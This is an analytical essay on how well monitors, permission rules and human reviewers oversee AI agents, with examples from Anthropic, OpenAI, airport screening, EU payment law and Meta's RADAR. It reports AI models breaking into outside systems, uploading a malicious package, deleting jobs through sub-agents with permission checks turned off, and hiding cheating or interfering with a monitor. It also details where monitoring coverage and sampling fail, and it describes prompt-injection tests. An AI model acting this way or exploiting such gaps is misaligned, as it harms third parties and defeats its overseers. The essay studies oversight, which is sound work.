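Even if the 0.2% sampling rate is right, it may not explain why nobody noticed the harmful runs. There were seven, including those from a fourth incident that Anthropic found later, and each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the monitor sampled whole runs, it had a 1.4% chance of sampling at least one of the seven. But if it sampled single steps, and each run had 500 of them, it had a more than 99.9% chance of sampling at least one of the 3,500 (1 − 0.998³⁵⁰⁰). In that case, either the sampled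 steps showed nothing wrong or the monitor failed to detect the harm in them.

A later test makes it credible that monitors fail to recognize some incidents they review. Anthropic ran newer offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the incidents it had initially disclosed. They caught all but the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They missed that incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

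### When the monitor makes the same mistake every time

The formula for k harmful actions assumes that each one gives the monitor a fresh chance. Suppose instead that the monitor recognises some kinds of harm every time and others never, and that an agent keeps repeating one kind. Then

chance of at least one catch = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ],

which can never exceed r, however often the agent acts. With 25% sampling, 50% recall and 20 harmful actions, independent chances would give 93%. If the monitor's mistakes repeat, the chance is 50%.

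This matters because part of Anthropic's case for low risk depends on repetition. As thezvi paraphrases it, a model would have to think about serious harm so often before succeeding that a monitor would catch it at least once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) similarly argues that older models would probably have shown warning signs if they had been steadily pursuing bad goals. The argument is sound for a model with a persistent bad aim and a monitor that can recognise it. It is much weaker for rare actions, which the *Alignment Risk Update* considers the main risk from some kinds of misalignment. The August report rightly assesses irreversible threats separately, because catching a later attempt doesn't help if the first one succeeded.

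The argument also fails wherever the sampling rate is zero, since 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ is zero for any k. The August report describes such a case, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* retells. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

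thezvi suggests giving every output some random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. Anthropic's monitors skip steps without tool calls, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous, and leave out some kinds of non-coding use. A small random sample of these would cost little and could show whether the theory holds.

### Searching every record

Harm that leaves a recognisable trace is easier to find by searching than by sampling, though a search can still miss cases. For its July disclosure, Anthropic had an AI agent search for transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, and scanned roughly 141,000 of them. It found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, in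 which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four incidents again and no others as severe.

A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have needed just as much reviewing, but with only about a 13% chance of including any of the seven harmful runs. The first pass did better because it was cheap enough to run on every transcript and looked for a trace that every incident of this kind had to leave. This was an easy test, however, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it ran the search. The same search might have missed the sub-agent that deleted jobs on a cluster, since it may not have left a web address to find.

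Searching also depends on the records having been kept. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards 30-day data retention for customers of its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. This is better than keeping nothing, but with 30-day retention, a search in August would not reach back to January.

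### How much OpenAI monitors

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the monitoring system from inside the company to estimate how much agent activity it covered and whether agents could in principle disable it. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff.

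Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports estimated coverage of roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure, because a company can monitor nearly all of its agents' coding traffic and still miss much of their other traffic.

A monitor with 90% recall that covers 75% to 94% of traffic would catch a single harmful action 68% to 85% of the time, if harm is spread evenly. That is far better than a 0.2% sample. But the unmonitored traffic is unlikely to be random. It may consist of particular tools or teams, and the monitor would miss every harmful action there.

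The estimate describes the system on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so it doesn't measure current coverage. The two researchers also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has told METR that it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

### What happens after a flag

After a monitor flags an action, a filter or a person can still dismiss it. At Anthropic, an automated second stage removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

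As with combined shortcuts, the losses multiply. Suppose the monitor samples 25% of potentially damaging calls and flags 90% of the harmful ones in that sample, the filter keeps 45% of those, and the researchers recognise 80% of what reaches them. Then about 8% of harmful calls end in a correct human judgement (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8). The filter is still hard to do without, because it cuts false alarms by 185 to 1. Without it, a queue of 50 false alarms would grow to 9,250, too many for anyone to read carefully.

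Companies have reported more testing of the automated parts of these systems than of the human reviewers. Anthropic measured how much its second stage misses, and a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The employee found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew of. thezvi's summary gives no error rate for the researchers who make the final judgement. Anthropic did find errors by human reviewers in a related process, where automated monitors flag flawed training environments. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. Reviewers of flagged agent actions could easily do the same, particularly if most of what they see is harmless.

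Outside reviews don't always fill this gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". They could assess the report's reasoning but could not independently check its figures.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Its evaluations now also include a check that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run.

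### Whom inspection deters

Random inspection can also prevent harm that it never detects. A tram company that checks one passenger in 20 makes fare dodging a bad bet if the fine is more than 20 times the fare. In general, inspection deters someone when

s × r × penalty > gain from breaking the rule,

provided that the person knows about the inspections and cares about the penalty.

Most harmful agent actions described so far don't fit this model. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong branches is trying to carry out the user's request and doesn't identify any rule against the deletion. There is also no obvious way to penalise an agent whose session ends with the task. Developers could train later versions on what the monitors catch, but thezvi warns that this would teach models to hide their misbehaviour.

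Telling a model that its work will be checked can have the same effect. In an experiment from the August report, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. When researchers told it they would check for cheating, it was not deterred and often tried to hide the cheating or interfere with the monitor. A model without this training may respond better.

People are easier to deter. An engineer tempted to start agents with their permission checks off may reconsider if a colleague could ask about it the following week. This works only if the engineer's sessions are in the logs the monitor samples from. The logs didn't include the sessions of the employee whose sub-agent deleted the jobs.

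## How can the loss of oversight be measured?

A team that weakens its checks usually sees nothing go wrong. Its log still has an approval for every action that ran, and serious harm is too rare for a few months without it to mean much. Suppose a team's agents attempt one seriously harmful action a year on average, and a reviewer stops 80% of them. Serious harm then gets through about once in five years with the reviewer and about once a year without. If the attempts come at random, the chance of no serious harm in the first three months is 95% with the reviewer (e^−0.05) and 78% without (e^−0.25). Three months without serious harm is therefore very weak evidence that the reviewer was unnecessary, but it is the evidence the team will have when someone proposes the next shortcut.

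### Drift toward an unseen limit

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of how safety margins shrink in industry. Workers constantly try small variations in how they do a job and tend to keep the ones that take less effort, while managers push to cut costs. Both pressures gradually move the work toward the limit of what is safe, and crossing that limit can cause an accident.

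Backup defences make a gradual loss of safety hard to notice. Breaching one of several defences "has no immediate, visible effect", because the others still hold. How far one person can safely relax a defence therefore depends on how far other people have relaxed theirs, which that person usually doesn't know. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

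Checks on agents could weaken in the same way. A developer might allow every Python command because a monitor reads the logs. The monitoring team might then sample fewer logs because developers must approve any risky action, and a manager might drop a second approval because the other two checks exist. Each decision is reasonable only if the other checks still work.

Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. It mostly leaves out companies that cut the same corners without an accident, or that noticed the drift and corrected it, so it can't show how fast drift happens or how often it leads to an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. Because its equations come from Rasmussen's own account, the simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but not that real organisations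 behave this way. Drift can also reverse. For example, when auto mode became the default in Claude Code, many broad "always allow" rules stopped having any effect.

Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure, and that making the limit visible to the people working near it is more promising. That requires measurement, since "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Where accidents are too rare to learn from, as in nuclear power, operators can test each defence separately while the plant runs. Teams using AI agents can likewise test each check to find out how often it catches harmful actions, without waiting for a disaster.

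### The share of harmful actions stopped in time

An agent's action can take several routes. It may match a standing permission, go to a person, go to a model reviewer, or run immediately and face a check later. Let wᵢ be the share of harmful actions that take route i, and rᵢ the share of those that the check on that route stops before they do harm. Then

share stopped in time = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

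A standing permission has an r of zero. For a late check, r counts only the catches that come soon enough.

The invented month of tool calls had ten harmful ones. Suppose four match a standing permission and run automatically, and the other six go to a tired person who stops 13.6% of them, the same rate as the paid testers. The share of harmful calls stopped is then 8.2% (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.136), or about 0.8 of the ten, and the log shows an approval for each of the nine or so that ran. Suppose the team then deletes its broadest rules, so that only one harmful call matches a permission, and sends the other nine to a model reviewer that catches 83% of them, the recall Anthropic reported for auto mode on real overreach. The share stopped rises to 75%, or about 7.5 of the ten.

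| Harmful calls stopped, out of ten | Four match a permission | One matches a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Tired person (13.6% recall) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Model reviewer (83% recall) | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Deleting the rules that let calls skip review achieves little while the reviewer is tired, and a better reviewer can't help with calls that still skip review. A team that measured only its rules or only its reviewer could easily try to fix the wrong one.

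The formula also fits the stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues. The reviewer stopped 29.7% of the forbidden changes it examined, but auto mode stopped only 19% of all forbidden changes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 26%. This implies that about 36% of forbidden changes skipped the reviewer (1 − 0.19 / 0.297), close to the 36.8% of all changes that skipped it.

When an action passes through two checks in a row, the team needs to know how often the backup catches what the main check misses. That rate may be much lower than the backup's usual rate. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of all the planted commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that auto mode allowed.

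The w's are hard to estimate because nobody has a full list of the harmful actions that agents attempt. A team can get a first estimate by taking a list of known dangerous calls and recording which route each would take under a copy of its developers' settings. The team doesn't need to run the calls or involve reviewers. However, the estimate depends on what the list covers, so a list of only deletions would miss a rule that lets data out.

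### What ordinary logs can add

Several cheaper measures can warn that oversight is weakening, though each has an innocent explanation or a blind spot.

| Measure | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions decided from stored rules | It rises, so people make fewer new decisions | It also rises when someone allows a harmless, frequent test command |
| Age and breadth of rules | Permissions outlive their purpose | One new rule for "python" can matter more than fifty old, narrow ones |
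| Decision time | It falls, so people may be skimming | Experts are faster, and a long wait may be a lunch break |
| Refusal rate | It falls, so people may be approving by reflex | It also falls when the agent improves |
| Time from action to detection | It grows, so harm lasts longer | It leaves out everything that nobody has detected |
| Share of actions outside all monitoring | It rises, so blind spots are growing | Unlogged actions may be missing from the total too |

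Decision times are more useful when compared with the difficulty of the decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises as the agent's operations become more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A reviewer who spends two seconds on both a long script and a request to list a folder probably isn't reading either.

A count of refusals can be misleading because some may be mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal by auto mode's reviewer, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But if the reviewer wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls under review has a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶). The refusals at Gusto could all have been mistakes, and although they probably weren't, someone would have to read a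 sample of them to find out.

Average detection time can get worse when oversight improves, because an incident is counted only once it is found. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. Any average calculated before then would have left that incident out, and including it would have added a detection time of about seven months.

To measure the share of actions that go unmonitored, a company should take the total from a source other than the monitor, such as its bill for model use. If the company paid for a billion tokens and the monitor's records account for 800 million, a fifth of the traffic is missing from the records. Without an independent total, the company could report full coverage when it had monitored only the actions it knew about.

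### Planting a harmless danger

Unlike these measures, a seeded test shows directly whether a reviewer would stop a harmful action. As in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the prompt shows a dangerous call, which never runs, in place of a real, harmless one. After the reviewer decides, the harness should reveal the test and show the real call for a normal decision. Otherwise, refusing the dangerous call would also block the harmless one, and approving it would authorise a call the reviewer hasn't seen.

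A planted test action that first appears in the approval prompt tests only the reviewer. To also test the rules that let some actions run without review, the tester has to insert it earlier, as a proposed tool call that the harness checks against those rules. Some of these calls will match a rule and run, so they need a harmless target, such as a database copy filled with invented customer records.

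The best planted actions are modeled on ones that agents have attempted. Anthropic describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both. These actions make good tests because each looks like a plausible next step, whereas a command to erase the whole disk during a web-design job would test only whether the reviewer is paying any attention.

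Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when they happen or what kind they are. A planted request must not be recognizable because it loads slowly or lacks the earlier steps that a real request would have. Its position in the session should also vary, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Whoever runs the test should choose the position at random before the session starts, because testing reviewers only when they have time would overstate how well they do when they are busy.

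The kind of danger should vary too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of trials didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent fake deletions may likewise do little to keep a reviewer alert to data leaks.

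#### Airport screening

Airports have used seeded tests for years. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and tells the screener afterwards whether they caught the planted item. Under EU rules, which many airports follow, a screener who catches too few of these items must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

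Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. The researchers then had 51 professional screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. After correction for how the images were chosen, 34% looked unrealistic, because the item sat at an impossible place or angle or because no attacker would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

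Unrealistic plants are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The gap between that figure and the 88% is a strong reason not to treat a score on plants as the true catch rate, though the two come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of realism alone. The scores are more useful for comparisons. Screeners who do well on projected images also do well on a separate certification test, so a falling score is worth investigating even if it overstates the true catch rate.

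#### Plants that change the reviewer

Planting targets often also makes danger seem more common, which changes how people respond. Chen and Howe tested this in simulated breast screening with volunteers who weren't radiologists. Two people usually view every image in Australia, but Chen and Howe had only one person view each. They used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without stayed about the same. In a simpler search for letters, people also took longer to declare an image clear (22.8 seconds compared with 13.5).

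A team that plants many test cases in a single week may measure reviewers when they are more suspicious than they will be the week after. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people's willingness to object changed more when the difference in target frequency was larger, which is consistent with this. To avoid the problem, the team can plant test cases very rarely, or keep planting them all the time, as airports do, so that the suspicion they cause is part of normal work.

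### Better judgement or more refusals

A reviewer can get a perfect score on dangerous plants by refusing everything. The test therefore needs harmless requests too, preferably ones that look risky. If H is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops and F is the share of harmless ones, signal detection theory gives

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a higher c means more reluctance to refuse.

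| Reviewer | Dangerous stopped | Harmless stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Volunteers, best display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Auto mode, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Auto mode's reviewer, ambiguous tasks | 29.7% | 31.9% | −0.1 | 0.5 |

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the best display made volunteers readier to refuse and also improved their judgement. Auto mode's second stage made the reviewer more reluctant to refuse and somewhat better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so it did more than loosen the rules. On the ambiguous tasks set by Ji and colleagues, the reviewer had no useful ability to tell the two apart, and a stricter setting would only have stopped more of both. These values assume bell curves of equal width, and the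 tests used very different actions, so only results from the same test can be compared fairly.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and the same command, such as "make clean && make", which clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The twins differ only in the tool that the command runs. Reviewers that relied on text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike, so their d′ was about zero no matter how many dangerous commands they stopped. Giving reviewers a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocking. Harm and false blocking both fell when the system ran the command once in a container, recorded what it did, and let the reviewer decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Testing only the dangerous tasks could have made reviewers that were merely suspicious appear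 to have good judgement.

### How many plants are enough

A reviewer who catches all 50 planted problems in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. After n planted problems without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n.

A reviewer must catch 299 planted errors in a row to show that their miss rate is below 1%. At one planted error each working day, that takes about 14 months, by which time the agent, the work and the reviewer's habits will probably have changed. To have an 80% chance of noticing that recall has fallen from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 planted errors before the fall and 200 after it.

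Pooling results across a team gives an answer sooner but can hide one careless reviewer. If ten people each see five planted dangers, someone who misses a fifth of all dangers still has a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). Model reviewers are far easier to test because a developer can show them thousands of planted dangers overnight.

Even when a model does the checking, repeating a planted attack tells us less than trying a new one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for each model would very probably be below 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the upper limit is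 closer to 4%.

The same test also shows why results with a check should be compared with results without one. When the testers turned permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That is good news about the models, but it left auto mode with almost nothing to catch, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it works.

### Disagreement about what is risky

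All these calculations assume that people agree on which actions are harmful. Turan tested this on the 125 agent actions from the fatigue simulation by having language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.52. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

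A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on 76% of actions. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47).

Recall can depend heavily on which reviewer sets the standard. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, leaving 38 that need a check, while the cautious one called only 45 safe, leaving 80. If a system stops exactly the pragmatic reviewer's 38, and the cautious reviewer considers all of them risky too, its recall is 100% by the pragmatic standard and 48% by the cautious one.

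Turan gave the simulated reviewers different attitudes, so some disagreement was inevitable, and the figure may not match disagreement among real engineers. Still, a team should settle what counts as harmful before a test, ideally with the people who own the systems at risk. Using only planted cases that everyone considers dangerous would probably leave only the easy ones. Reporting contested cases separately would keep them in the test without making the score depend on how cautious one person is.

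### Who should do the measuring

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers with a minimum decision time can leave the prompt open and read something else, and those with a target for refusals can refuse harmless requests. Airport screeners whose jobs depend on spotting projected images of weapons may learn to look for signs of a fake instead of weapons. Mitchell and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law and add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, because a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They suggest responding to a missed test item with a break, a change of task or more training. That seems wise, since people who fear punishment have more reason to game the test.

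Developers of model reviewers have the same temptation, because they can tune a model to the planted attacks they know. Anthropic and the safety company Apollo Research reduced this risk in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen auto mode. Apollo then tested the updated version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation of the examples. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught.

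Outside testers have less reason to want a flattering result, but they depend on the company for access and often for permission to publish. After one of its staff tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed some of its own staff only a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade the monitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which draws on internal access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handles redactions well by stating that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

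Outside evaluators have gained more lasting access since October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Evaluators with such access could plant tests that neither the reviewers nor the developers know about. They could also compare the company's monitoring records with its computing bills, since they can't count the sessions missing from the records by looking at the records alone.

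## Which shortcuts can be justified?

A shortcut saves the cost of a check on every action, and occasionally lets through harm that the check would have stopped. Let c be the cost of one check, h the chance that an action is harmful, r the recall of the check and H the cost of the harm. On average, skipping the check saves more than it loses when

h × r × H < c.

Suppose a standing permission covers calls with a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, each harmful call destroys 500 minutes of work, and a prompt takes 30 seconds to read. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of harmful calls saves an average of 48 seconds per call (0.002 × 0.8 × 500 minutes), so the prompt is worthwhile. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers saves only 8 seconds, so it isn't. If each harmful call destroys 50,000 minutes of work, the prompt is worthwhile with either reviewer.

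It is fairer to compare a shortcut with the best check the team could afford, which may be a model reviewer, than with a tired human reviewer. Almost any shortcut seems to give up little oversight when the alternative is a tired reviewer.

The inequality also shows what makes a shortcut safe. Being able to undo the action matters most because it largely determines H, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. Limiting the permission to a specific action and target keeps h close to its value when the user gave permission. An expiry date and a way to revoke the permission sooner protect against later changes in the facts.

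Other safeguards matter because the estimates may be wrong. If h is a hundred times higher than estimated, a cap on the number of actions or the amount of money still limits the total loss. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions, or it could remove every other limit. Someone also has to measure how much harm gets through, and a bad result should bring back the full check without a new debate.

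### How payment law allows exceptions

Banks have worked under rules like these since September 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer confirms a payment with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

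Authentication produces a code that the bank may accept only once (Article 4). The customer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid (Article 5). An agent with this kind of approval to pay a supplier 100 euros couldn't use it to pay someone else 5,000 euros. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the named payees, but Article 5 doesn't cover how the customer divides the total among them.

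#### Small and familiar payments

Article 16 lets the bank skip authentication for an online payment of up to 30 euros if the customer's earlier online payments since the last full authentication total no more than 100 euros, or number no more than five. Both limits cover only previous payments, so on a literal reading, a thief could take 130 euros under the running total (100 + 30) or 180 under the count (6 × 30) before the bank must authenticate again. The loss is therefore limited even if the bank has badly misjudged the risk.

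Two other exemptions resemble "always allow" rules. Article 13 lets customers keep a list of trusted payees and pay them without authentication. Article 14 exempts repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee after the customer has authenticated the first. The trusted-payee exemption is weak in that it has no limit on the amount, but the customer must pass the full check to create or change the list. Permission rules for agents need the same protection, because an agent that can edit its own rules can allow itself any action.

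Permission to view an account without strong authentication also expires. Customers can look at their balance and the last 90 days of payments this way, but the bank must require strong authentication again once 180 days have passed since it was last applied (Article 10).

#### Larger payments and measured fraud

Article 18 allows the bank to skip authentication for payments of up to 500 euros if a real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious, such as unusual spending or signs of malware. The bank's fraud rate must also stay within a limit that depends on the size of the payment.

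| Largest payment | Fraud limit for cards | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

These limits roughly follow the inequality above, because the tolerated chance of fraud falls as the payment gets larger. At these limits, the expected loss to fraud is 13 cents on a 100-euro card payment, 15 cents on a 250-euro payment and 5 cents on a 500-euro payment.

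If its fraud rate exceeds the limit, the bank must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter (Article 20). Auditors must examine the method and the figures every year. The underlying payments directive adds a financial incentive, because if the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears the loss from an unauthorised payment only if they acted fraudulently.

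The fraud rate covers authenticated and exempt payments together, so it can stay low even when an exemption lets through a lot of fraud. Suppose 90% of a bank's card payments by value go through the full check and have a fraud rate of 0.05%, while the exempt 10% have a rate of 0.8%. The overall rate is 0.125%, so the bank can keep exempting payments of up to 100 euros, even though its exempt payments have sixteen times the fraud rate of the others. Regulators can detect this because Article 21 requires banks to record fraud separately for each exemption.

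#### The replacement law

These figures still apply, although the EU is replacing the directive behind them. On 2 November, Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to vote, so nothing had become law. According to Zammit and Savona, the compromise text keeps multi-factor authentication and clarifies the exemptions. A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR* adds that new technical standards will replace Regulation 2018/389 and adjust the exemptions, possibly with different thresholds for consumers and businesses. Most of the new standards are due 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force (PwC Legal, 2026), so the current thresholds will probably last into 2028.

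#### From payments to agents

A finance agent could use these rules almost unchanged. For example, it might pay three named suppliers up to 30 euros at a time and 100 euros in total before a person has to approve another payment. Most agent actions are harder to cap because they can't be measured in euros, and a limit of five commands gives little protection if one of them can delete a database.

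Fraud is also easier to count than agent errors, because customers notice missing money and complain. Nobody may notice that an agent sent a file to the wrong place, so a team would need seeded tests to estimate the error rate. Two quarters is too long to wait when agents take thousands of actions a day.

The team must also decide in advance which total to divide the missed harmful calls by, because a team under pressure to keep a shortcut will be tempted to choose the total that gives the lower rate. In the invented month, a reviewer with 83% recall lets through 1.7 of the ten harmful calls. That is about 0.35% of the calls that leave the sandbox and run, nearly three times the loosest card limit, but 0.03% of all 5,000 calls, well within that limit.

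### Verdicts on the common shortcuts

| Shortcut | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-time approval of an exact action | Justified | It covers one action and ends with it, though the prompt must show the effects |
| Narrow rule, such as one test command in one project | Justified if it expires | The command stays the same, but the scripts it runs can change |
| Rule for a whole interpreter, such as Python | Not justified outside a sandbox | It covers nearly any effect and has no cap |
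| Session trust | Justified only for actions that someone can undo | It covers requests that the user hasn't seen |
| Plan approval | Justified for the goal and routine steps, not for irreversible ones | The user approves before the exact commands exist |
| Parallel check on read-only actions | Justified if the agent can't send data out before the verdict | The harness can discard what the agent read, but not what it has sent |
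| Parallel check on writing actions | Not justified unless someone can undo the effects | The action may finish before the verdict |
| Sampling as the only check | Not justified where one action can do serious harm | Most harmful actions never reach the reviewer |
| Sampling as a second check | Justified | It adds some protection and shows what the first check misses |

Some of these verdicts depend heavily on the details. A rule that lets an agent email one auditor restricts the recipient but not the attachment, which was the dangerous part of the invoice example. A good rule restricts whatever could cause the harm, so this one should also limit which files the agent can attach.

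Session trust needs a cap on the number of actions as well as a restriction to reversible ones, because a thousand edits may be practically impossible to sort out even if each could be reversed. Having the developer review the changes after every 50 edits, say, keeps them manageable to undo.

The division between reading and writing follows the TLS rule for early data, but adds the requirement that an agent's reads cannot leak anything. Searching a project folder meets this requirement, but opening a web address that the agent wrote does not.

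Sampling can still serve as the only check on small, frequent faults, such as badly formatted reports, where no single fault does much harm.

### Code changes without a human reviewer

Meta has tried something like the payment rules on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

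RADAR first checks where a change comes from. Many come from an agent following preset instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents (failures in live systems), few reverted changes and few rejections by people. Meta also limits how many changes can come from each set in a day.

Next, a statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 20% of these changes can continue, or the safest 50% for instructions with a strong record. An AI reviewer then reads the code and approves it only if it is highly confident and finds no sign of risk. Approved changes from agents take effect after a set delay, so a person can still reject them. Changes that people wrote have a stricter default limit, the safest 5%, and some still get human review afterwards.

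RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

#### Why the low incident rate proves little

Meta gave RADAR the changes that were unlikely to cause trouble and sent the difficult ones to human reviewers. The easier changes would be expected to cause less trouble whoever reviewed them, so the one-fiftieth figure doesn't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do.

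Sorting changes by risk can produce a large gap in incident rates even if nobody reviews anything. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is about one thirteenth that of the flagged group ((0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.074). RADAR applies stricter limits and several other filters, so sorting may explain most of the fiftyfold difference.

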